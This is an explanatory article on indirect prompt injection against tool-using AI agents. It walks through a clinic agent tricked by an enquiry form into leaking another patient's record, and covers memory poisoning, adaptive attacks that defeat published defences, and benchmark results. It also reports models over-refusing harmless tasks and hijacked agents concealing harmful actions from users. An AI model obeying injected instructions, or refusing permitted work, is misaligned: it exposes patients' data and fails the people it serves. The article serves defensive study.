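# Prompt injection through inbound messages in clinical and transactional systems

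## How can a message from a stranger steer a system that acts?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The attacker places instructions in something the model will read, and the model follows them although neither the organisation running the software nor the person using it authorised them. If the model can only write, the attack can only affect what it writes, though even a false summary can be harmful. But organisations now connect models to web forms, inboxes and patient portals, and give them tools to search records, send emails, change bookings or place orders. A model with such tools is called an agent. When an agent handles messages from the public, anyone who can fill in a contact form can send text to a program with access to private records.

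### From text to action

Suppose a clinic has an enquiry form on its website and an agent that handles the enquiries. The agent has tools to look up a patient, send a reply, move an appointment and queue a repeat prescription.

Each time the model runs, it receives one long text, called its context. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for defending agents, lists the contents: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), descriptions of the tools, the user's request, and a record of everything the agent has done and received so far. The clinic writes the system prompt and the tool descriptions. The enquiry and any document the agent fetches are untrusted input, meaning text written by someone with no authority to direct the system.

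The model's output is text too. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in values such as a patient's name and date of birth. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software reads the request, runs the database query or sends the email, adds the result to the context and returns it all to the model, which writes either another call or a final answer. At the clinic, that software logs in to the booking and records systems with the clinic's credentials, so the model doesn't have or need a password.

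An ordinary enquiry, from a patient who wants to move Tuesday's appointment to Thursday, goes like this:

1. The website passes the message to the agent's software, which starts a new run.
2. The software assembles the context: system prompt, tool descriptions, a short request to deal with the new enquiry, and the patient's message.
3. The model writes a call to the lookup tool, using the name and date of birth in the message.
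4. The software runs the search under the clinic's login and adds the patient's record to the context.
5. The model, working from the longer context, writes a call to move the appointment, and the software makes the change.
6. The model writes a call to send a confirmation, the software sends it, and the run ends.

A second message comes through the same form. It also asks about an appointment, but it contains an instruction to look up a different patient and put that person's details in the reply. The first two steps go as before. At step 3 the model may write a lookup for the patient the sender named. The software would allow the lookup, because the request is well formed, the clinic provided the tool and the login is valid. The second patient's record would then enter the context, and the confirmation would send it to a stranger. Security people call this exfiltration, which means moving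 data out of a system to someone not entitled to it.

The sender's words enter at step 2, when the software copies them into the same context as the clinic's instructions. They can affect what the system does at step 3, when the model picks a tool and the values to pass to it. Checking the format of the call would not help much. OpenAI's *Function calling*, another developer guide, describes a strict mode that makes every call match its declared format. That can ensure the appointment field holds the right kind of text, but it doesn't check who was entitled to move the appointment.

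Wen and colleagues distinguish between control-flow and data-flow manipulation by injected text. In control-flow manipulation, the text changes which tool the model calls, as when a question about opening hours ends in a prescription request. In data-flow manipulation, the sequence of tools stays the same but the text changes a value, so the model can call the right tool at the right moment for the wrong patient. Data-flow manipulation is harder to spot in a log that lists only tool names.

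The text also stays in the context for the rest of the run, so the model processes it again before every later call. Text from an enquiry form is there from the start. Wen and colleagues measured how much staying in the context longer helps an attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, with no defence in place. In four-round tasks, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) was 60.5% when the text entered in the first round, 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third. In three-round tasks, the drop between the first two rounds was smaller, from 40.3% to 35.0%.

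### The confused deputy

Computer security called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

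Every line of the compiler's code was correct. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone without authority induces to use its own authority on their behalf. The clinic's agent fits this definition closely. The records system checks whether the agent may read a chart, and it may. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of how agents receive and pass on authority, summarizes the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

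In Hardy's case the doubt was over whose authority the compiler was using, but with an agent, according to *Silent Egress* (2026), it is over what the person in charge intended, because the agent cannot reliably tell a user's request from instructions inside the content it fetched. Hardy's repair was to have each user hand the compiler a token instead of a file name, which both identified the file and carried permission to write to it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that any such repair exists for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable" because they do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. He advises assuming that the attacker has direct access to whatever tools the model can call, which for the clinic means the patient lookup, the outgoing mail,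 the diary and the prescription queue.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for cases where a logged-in user asks an agent for something that the agent may see but the user may not, such as a list of all employees' salaries. The wider sense, which also covers strangers who never log in, is more useful for inbound messages.

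### Direct, indirect, and two things it is not

In September 2022, the software developer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He started from examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before, in which text submitted for translation made GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, print something else instead of a translation. Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Goodside's examples are direct prompt injection, because the person typing the text was also the person using the model.

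Five months later, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form, in which someone other than the user writes the instructions and leaves them where the model will come across them. The paper distinguished passive delivery, in which the attacker plants text on a web page for a search to retrieve, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends it, for instance by email. In one demonstration, a single incoming email made a test application that could read mail, look through an address book and send messages forward the attack to the user's contacts. In another, Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, shut down a conversation when a user typed certain forbidden prompts but followed the same prompts when they came in through a web page. These demonstrations used early-2023 systems, several of them mock-ups, and show that the attack is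 possible but don't measure how often it works.

The clinic's form is a case of indirect injection, because the agent processes the enquiry on the clinic's behalf and the sender is not its user. If patients could talk to the agent through a chat window on the clinic's website, the same words typed there would be direct injection. A patient whose record leaks is harmed either way, but the distinction matters to the clinic because a chat session can require a login and a form entry usually does not.

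Prompt injection is hard to define exactly because an honest enquiry is also an instruction from a stranger. "Please move my appointment" asks the agent to act. Siu and colleagues therefore do not count every outside instruction as an attack; a recipe that gives an oven temperature is harmless to a cooking assistant. They define indirect injection as an action that does not serve the task the user authorised and that follows an instruction from a source the system has not authenticated. Emailing out the customer database during a request to summarise emails meets both conditions.

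The test works for the clinic's second message but is less reliable in borderline cases. Siu and colleagues give the example of a recipe page that tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment cards to use. They call this a security violation even though paying serves the task, yet their formal rule would allow it, because the rule passes any outside instruction whose resulting action serves the task. A message asking the clinic to move somebody else's appointment raises the same problem. Moving appointments is the agent's job, but whether this move is legitimate depends on who is asking, and the text may not include that information.

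Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which someone tries to get a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse to anyone, such as instructions for a biological weapon. In prompt injection, the attacker usually requests something ordinary. Clinic staff are permitted to look up patients and do so all day, so an injected request for the same lookup is wrong only because of who made it. A model that resists jailbreaks well may therefore still be vulnerable to prompt injection, as Siu and colleagues note about the direct form.

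Phishing works on people. An employee reads a message, believes it, and clicks a link or gives up a password. A prompt injection can work without any employee reading the message, so staff training, the usual remedy for phishing, does little to prevent it. In *Prompt injection attacks*, Armitage (2025), a British GP writing about healthcare agents, illustrates the difference with EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot office assistant that would have let an emailed prompt extract a user's data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers were affected.

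### What the sender needs

The sender needs a way to submit text that the agent will read, such as a web form, an email address, or any free-text field that ends up in a record.

The sender does not need an account with the clinic, a stolen password, malware or knowledge of which model the clinic uses. Greshake and colleagues stressed that the attack takes less technical skill than older attacks on machine learning and almost no knowledge of the model. In one of their tests, the planted text gave only a goal, to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and the model produced the conversation without further instructions. Likewise, the sender does not need to know which tools the model can use, because the model's job is to translate plain-language requests into tool calls.

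An attacker does not even need to know anything about the victim. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an outside supplier controlled only the text attached to its own product, and wrote generic directions there without information about any user. The personal agent that read this text had legitimate access to the user's preferences and history, and used these private details to build a tailored case for the product. Across three test environments, the share of simulated users who approved the product rose by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points over neutral text. The simulated users were language models, so these figures are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

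Knowing the system still helps an attacker. David C expects that attackers will usually need several attempts to refine a message, and that failed tool calls may expose them. Whether a sender can make several attempts depends partly on when the agent acts.

### Acting on arrival, or later

An incoming message triggers the clinic's agent to run. This arrangement is old for the field. In September 2022, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. Willison recorded that strangers were soon dictating its replies.

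Commercial products now offer the same arrangement with tools attached. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an event such as a new database entry can start an agent without a person present. Microsoft's *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio* shows builders how to set up a trigger that fires when an email reaches a monitored inbox. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the trigger sends the agent a message containing information about the event, and the builder can add instructions to that message, so a stranger's words and the builder's directions can arrive together. The run also uses the builder's credentials, and all actions happen "as you", according to Microsoft's *Add event triggers*. A Microsoft notice reposted by the IT firm itelio announced a public preview, from 30 July 2026, of triggers that run on an end user's credentials instead.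 An agent misled by a malicious message would then act with the end user's access rather than the builder's.

With delayed triggering, the message sits in the inbox until an employee asks about it. For example, a receptionist asks the agent to summarise the morning's enquiries, the agent fetches them, and the planted instruction enters its context along with the rest. Wen and colleagues give this as one reason indirect injection can do more damage than direct injection, because an innocent user triggers it with an ordinary request for the content.

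When an agent replies within a minute, the sender quickly learns whether the message worked and can send a revised one. The sender gets no such feedback when the message waits for a receptionist, who might also notice an odd answer from the system, though not necessarily the tool calls behind it.

The wait can be much longer if the agent keeps notes between runs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which a document corrupts an agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later. Greshake and colleagues built a small version in 2023. Their test agent saved part of an injected instruction to its notes, behaved normally after a reset, and was influenced by the instruction again when the user asked it to read the notes. If the clinic's agent kept such notes on patients, an enquiry from March could affect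 how it handled a prescription request in April, even though the April message would look clean.

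## Why does the model not simply ignore instructions in a message?

The clinic could add a line to its system prompt telling the agent to ignore any instructions in an enquiry. That helps a little, but the model receives both the line and the stranger's message as text in its context, with no separate channel for text that it must obey.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words converted to numbers. Before each run, a software library turns the whole context into one sequence of tokens, with tags to mark where the operator's text, the user's text and a tool's output each begin. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for training models to resist injection, notes that a well-written library prevents text inside a message from forging a real tag. So a stranger can't literally turn an enquiry into a system prompt.

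A tag that marks where text came from is only a token or two. The model computes each new token from everything before it, and nothing in that computation stops the words under one tag from influencing the result as strongly as the words under another. Training gives the model a statistical tendency to favour instructions under the operator's tag, but this tendency can fail on a message unlike those in the training data.

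Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tags matter inside four open models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to text written by real users but tagged as tool output. Depending on the model, the classifier on average rated this text 76% to 88% likely to be the user's and at most 20% likely to be a tool's. The models identified the speaker mostly from the style of the text.

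How strongly a planted command registered as user text also predicted whether the attack worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. This is a problem for the clinic because its patients write the way users do.

### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

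SQL injection resembles prompt injection, but it has a reliable cure, the parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as "find the patient whose surname is ___", and supplies the visitor's text separately instead of pasting it into the command. The database parses the command and treats the visitor's text only as the value for the blank, so in this example it just compares the text with surnames. This protection covers every possible input, so nobody has to judge whether the text looks hostile.

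In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed giving the model privilege levels. In his National Cyber Security Centre article, David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, but a model only predicts the next token, so it has no separate place for a stranger's text. He expects developers who rely on the comparison to assume that a proper fix exists, which he doubts, and to build systems that depend on it.

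He also fears a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, as firms add language models to most of their applications. SQL injection dates from the 1990s but peaked around 2010, by which time SQL was a core part of many websites. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

His argument concerns current models and doesn't rule out a better design in future. Some researchers have tried changing the design. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposal to add a source signal to every token, so that the label covers the whole message instead of appearing only at its edge. The model would still have to learn how to use the signal.

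### Telling the model, and marking the text

The simplest defence is the clinic's extra line. Wallace and colleagues tested a thorough version on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a system message that spelled out which sources outrank which, and found that training the model on examples worked far better. A variant called sandwiching repeats the operator's instruction after the untrusted text. Guo and colleagues found that sandwiching made GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, more robust but slightly less capable. After they trained the same model to resist injection, such additions brought little benefit and a larger loss of ability, and some made the model both less robust and less capable.

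Input marking puts delimiters around outside text and instructs the model to treat everything between them as data. According to David C, Microsoft found that marking makes injection harder, and even simple XML tags can help. The clinic could do this today without access to the model's internals. But the delimiters are tokens in the same sequence as the message, and they work only to the extent that the model has learned to treat the marked text as data.

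Test results for such defences can mislead, because many tests use a fixed list of known attacks. A real sender can revise the message in response to the particular defence, which is called an adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, including input marking. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most of them had found success rates near zero.

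### Training the model to rank its sources

The instruction hierarchy is a ranking of instructions by source that the model learns in training. In the 2024 version, system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool output. Wallace and colleagues built two kinds of training example. For harmless instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to write the whole poem. For hostile instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction. Robustness rose by up to 63% on their main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, but they still expected powerful attacks to work.

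They also assumed, for simplicity, that any instruction found while browsing or using a tool was hostile. That assumption suits search results, but an agent that applied it to a patient's email would ignore a request to move Tuesday's appointment.

Guo and colleagues state the current rule more precisely, with a level for developers between system and user. The rule starts with every response the model could make. Going down the ranking, it keeps only the remaining responses that satisfy each level's instructions, and it skips any level that would leave none. A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts unless it conflicts with a higher one. The malicious message to the clinic asks for another patient's details, and if the clinic never wrote a rule against that, there is no conflict and the ranking allows the request. If the clinic did write such a rule, the model still needs information about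 whether the sender is the patient, which a ranking of sources can't provide.

The ranking also depends on the software labeling each piece of text correctly. A trigger that puts a stranger's email and the builder's directions in one message, as Copilot Studio's can, may give both the same rank.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instruction levels, using a second model to write new attacks during training. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They then paid 127 remote workers, with bounties for success, to attack the original and trained models and refine their attempts. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, or 7.1% when another model also checked the output. Only about 0.4% of individual attempts against the trained model worked, but workers made an average of 52 attempts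 per task. The tasks were things like keeping a PIN secret, so the results provide little direct evidence about an agent reading mail.

Training a model to rank instructions can also make it refuse legitimate requests. For example, it can score well on security by learning to refuse whenever a password appears. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these requests, average robustness rose from 0.941 to 0.957, but helpfulness on their safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

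### Training against attacks

Other research focuses on separating the trusted request from the untrusted data. StruQ, from 2025, gives untrusted data its own message type and trains the model on simulated injections to follow only the trusted part. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, from overlapping teams, add preference training. Each training example includes data containing a planted instruction, an answer that follows the real request, and an answer that follows the planted instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second.

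Preference training normally also holds the model close to a frozen copy of its original self, so that it doesn't lose its general abilities. Chen and colleagues identified a flaw in applying this to injection. The frozen copy reads the same poisoned example and tends to obey the stray instruction, so staying close to it preserves some of the weakness. An ideal model would respond to a poisoned message exactly as the original model responds to the clean one:

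P_ideal(answer | message with injection) = P_original(answer | same message without it)

The trainers can compute the right-hand side because they planted the injection themselves and still have the clean message. Their method, SecPO, gives the frozen copy the clean message and otherwise leaves the training formula unchanged. They also made the practice attacks much stronger by having an attacking model make 240 attempts at each training example and keeping the best one.

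The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, without a defence and after each kind of training. In the adaptive tests, an attack counted as a success if any one of up to 800 tries worked.

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tasks, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Instruction tasks, adaptive attack | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
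| AgentDojo, adaptive attack | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

Against an adaptive attacker on AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign was barely better than no defence, although it did nearly as well as SecPO on the fixed attacks. SecPO's improvement was large, and the model did about as well on ordinary tasks as before. SecPO also raised the average cost of a successful attack from about $6 to about $35. That is still small compared with the value of a clinic's records, although the test favoured the attacker, who knew the surrounding prompt and data and got feedback on each try.

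Some of the remaining failures would be hard to notice. Chen and colleagues examined 140 successful attacks on another agent benchmark, and in 75 of them the agent also completed the user's real task.

More fundamentally, SecPO trains for a different goal from the one the clinic needs. Chen and colleagues separate three goals for a defence: to disregard the injected text, to process it as data without obeying it, and to follow an instruction in untrusted text only when it is consistent with the trusted request. SecPO trains for the first, and the low figures in the table come from tasks where ignoring the planted text was always right. An agent that acts on patients' requests needs the third, and Chen and colleagues say that achieving it reliably is an open problem. They also warn that an instruction can be relevant to the task without being authorised.

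### Screening messages before the model reads them

A detector is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that examines incoming text and blocks or flags apparent injections. The clinic could add one without changing its main model. The crudest detectors search for known phrases, and David C advises against relying on them because a message can be reworded in endless ways. He is also wary of any product marketed as a way to "stop" prompt injection.

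Even with better detectors, attacks are hard to identify because honest messages contain instructions too. A patient might write "Cancel my Thursday appointment and send the letter to my new address," which includes a command to change a record. After finding the missing letter, a patient might write "Please ignore my last message." An imperative sentence is therefore not evidence of an attack, and the malicious message sent to the clinic differs from an honest one mainly in whose record the sender asks about.

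*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about actions. Sending an email may be a legitimate next step or the result of a planted instruction, so screening content is not enough. The system pauses after each tool result and reruns the agent's next decision on a copy of the text with the instructions removed, without carrying anything out. If the agent no longer proposes the action, the system treats the original text as the likely cause, cleans it and lets the agent continue. No attack succeeded in the main AgentDojo tests, and the false-positive rate on harmless tasks was between 2.06% and 5.15%. In those tasks, the user's request justifies the action independently of the text the agent fetched, but at the clinic, the patient's message is often the only reason to move an appointment, so a legitimate change could fail the same check.

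A false-positive rate of a few per cent is high for a busy inbox. Suppose a clinic group receives 10,000 messages a month, 10 of them are attacks, and its detector catches 9 of the 10. These numbers and the false-alarm rates in the table are assumptions, though the first two rates are close to the ends of the range that Zhang and colleagues measured.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Honest messages flagged | Attacks flagged | Share of flags that are attacks |
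|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 2% | about 200 | 9 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 9 | 47% |

At a 2% false-alarm rate, staff would check about 23 flagged messages for every attack they found, and would probably start approving them without careful checks. If the software blocked flagged messages automatically, about 200 patients a month would get no answer, including some who had asked for medicine. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. One attack in ten already gets through in this example, and an attacker who learned which message had worked could send it again.

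A cautious model can also leave harmless tasks unfinished, even without a detector. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of harmless tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents have to act on what they read, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. They attribute much of Opus's shortfall to excessive refusals.

### Can a learned boundary be good enough?

Many useful safeguards are imperfect. Offices depend on spam filters that make mistakes, so a model that nearly always follows its operator's instructions might also be acceptable, even though nothing forces it to follow them.

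The case for this has become stronger in 2026. Chen and colleagues trained their model on short text tasks, yet it also resisted new methods of attack, held up in long agent tasks, and withstood instructions written on images in every test, with up to 1,600 tries allowed. Memorised phrases alone would hardly explain these results, which count against Ye and colleagues' conclusion that models resist injection mainly by memorising known attacks. If that conclusion were right, defenders would have to patch one phrasing after another. Ye and colleagues suggest using their classifier to check whether a defence changes how a model represents its sources or merely adds patterns to recognise, and a model like Chen's would be a good one to test.

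OpenAI has applied adversarial training on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a group of defending models against each other, rewarding the attacker for hijacking a defender and the defenders for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks. They used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6, which was hijacked in fewer than 4% of attempts in one exercise that was not part of its training. They still describe robustness as "far from solved".

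Whether a learned boundary is good enough depends on what happens when it fails. If the clinic's agent only sorts enquiries into folders, an occasional successful injection means a misfiled message, and a well-trained model is probably adequate. If the agent can send out records or queue prescriptions, one success in a year could be a serious breach. Average error rates are a poor guide to this risk because attackers look for messages that get through and can keep trying. David C advises against using a language model where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, and otherwise puts more trust in ordinary software that limits what the agent can do, whatever it has read.

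## How often do current models obey injected instructions?

An organisation needs those outside limits more if its model fails often. Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, measured how often models fail in a public competition sponsored by leading AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) published the results in March as *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

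### The Gray Swan competition

Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents running on 13 models. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The competition had 41 scenarios, though the rates for individual models exclude four from an opening round. In 18 scenarios the agent called tools, in areas such as healthcare, finance and online shopping. In 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer by reading screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard (computer use). In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of content that the agent would read and had to make the agent take one harmful action. In one, a user asked the agent to check for urgent mail. The attacker controlled the text of a marketing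 email and had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, the attack also had to stay hidden from the user, so a language model judged whether the agent's final reply gave it away. After a successful attack in these scenarios, a user who read only the reply would have had no reason to look further. The agent's log would show the tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively.

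Because an attack counts only if it also passes the check on the reply, the published rates are lower than the rates at which agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the check, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only about 24% passed, so it must have taken the harmful action roughly four times as often as its published rate of 0.5%. The higher figures are more relevant to a clinic agent that acts as soon as an enquiry arrives, because no user is waiting for a reply.

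Attacks on agents that call tools, like the clinic's, succeeded 4.82% of the time, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, because Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, which they suspect looked more like the models' safety training material. The order also varied by model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded much more often in computer use (16.2%) than in tool use (8.9%).

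The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. An attacker who finds a message that works on a strong model can therefore expect it to work on many weaker ones with little rewriting.

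The competition favoured attackers, who could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off their separate filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who send a follow-up after seeing the agent's response.

### Newer models

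The 13 models now have successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July report on the model's abilities and risks, gives results on a later Gray Swan benchmark with 28 new scenarios. The benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks that people wrote against other models, selected because they worked on many of those models. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

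The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, was at 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% for 15. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have extra safeguards, so that difference did not favour Claude. However, Gray Swan had given the companies in the first competition the attacks on their own models, and companies that trained on those attacks may have an advantage on a similar test.

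Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the competition and Opus 5's 0.2% on the benchmark can't be compared directly, because the rate depends on which attacks are used. When Dziemian and colleagues reran only the successful attacks, Opus 4.5's rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 8.5% to 45%. Similarly, GPT-5.6's 3.1% here is close to the rate of under 4% that OpenAI reported from its own exercise, but the two tests used different attacks.

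Anthropic has since replaced Opus 5 with Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), the new model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported, but is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists text pasted into user messages among the things the new model handles differently. A clinic whose software pastes each enquiry into a user message, instead of delivering it as a tool result, should test that arrangement before changing models.

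The benchmark comparison also predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, September 2026) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). The ranking of companies may have changed since July.

### Settings and safeguards

Anthropic also ran adaptive attacks on Opus 5 in coding, computer use and browsing. The coding and computer use attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results, and the browsing attacks came from professional testers. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended thinking, writing out their reasoning before acting.

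| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Each row is a separate test, so figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. None of the three tests covers an agent like the clinic's, which reads messages and calls business tools.

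The safeguards differ too. The coding and computer-use tests used probes, which inspect each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. The browser test used Anthropic's "auto mode", which checks incoming content and adds a second program that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. With auto mode on, even Opus 4.8 failed in only one of 129 scenarios, so most of its protection in that test came from outside the model. Anthropic offers auto mode in some of its own products. For a clinic that builds its own agent, the figures without safeguards are the relevant ones unless it adds something equivalent.

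Zero failures in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent encounters, the result would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

A model that resists injection well in one setting may do badly in another. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, and 5.9% of the time against the mid-range Sonnet 5. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos and 0.93% against Sonnet. Extended thinking has no consistent effect, since it made Opus 4.8 safer at coding but more vulnerable in the browser.

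Earlier in the year, the differences between settings were even larger. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. In a test of computer use, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, direct injection through a chat rarely worked, but injection through tools and outside content worked more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A vendor's figure for chat attacks is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the clinic's form.

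### Repeated attempts

A sender who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time, so the formula predicts that at least one of 15 attempts will succeed about 3.0% of the time. Anthropic measured 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the smallest value that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. Attacks on other models also succeeded less often than the formula predicts.

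| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The likely explanation is that successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios. Suppose a model never failed in 27 of the 28 scenarios and failed 5.6% of the time in the last one. Its average failure rate for one attempt would still be 0.2%. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the average chance of at least one success would be 2.1%, close to what Anthropic measured, because attempts at the 27 safe scenarios would never succeed. But in the weak scenario, an attacker would have a 58% chance of success within 15 attempts and a 99.7% chance within 100.

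That example is invented, but Anthropic's computer-use test had a similar result. Without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the successes had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about 9 of the 14 scenarios.

This makes an average hard for the clinic to use. If its agent resembles one of the safe scenarios, an attacker could send thousands of messages and fail every time, but if it resembles the weak scenario, a persistent attacker will almost certainly succeed. The clinic can't tell from a published benchmark which case applies, so it would have to test its own agent with its own tools and prompts.

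Attackers can also send an unlimited number of messages to a public inbox. If the clinic group in the earlier example received 10 attacks a month, each as good as the benchmark attacks and with an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 21%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1%, it would be about 98%. At 0.2%, an attacker would need about 350 messages for a 50% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 messages, which cost very little to send, would give an 86% chance.

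Most real attackers would probably do worse than this, because Gray Swan picked attacks that had already worked on several models. A clinic can also limit how many messages one sender submits, and it may notice a run of strange enquiries. But an attacker who finds a message that works can reuse it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Successes in the competition also kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that people were running out of ideas.

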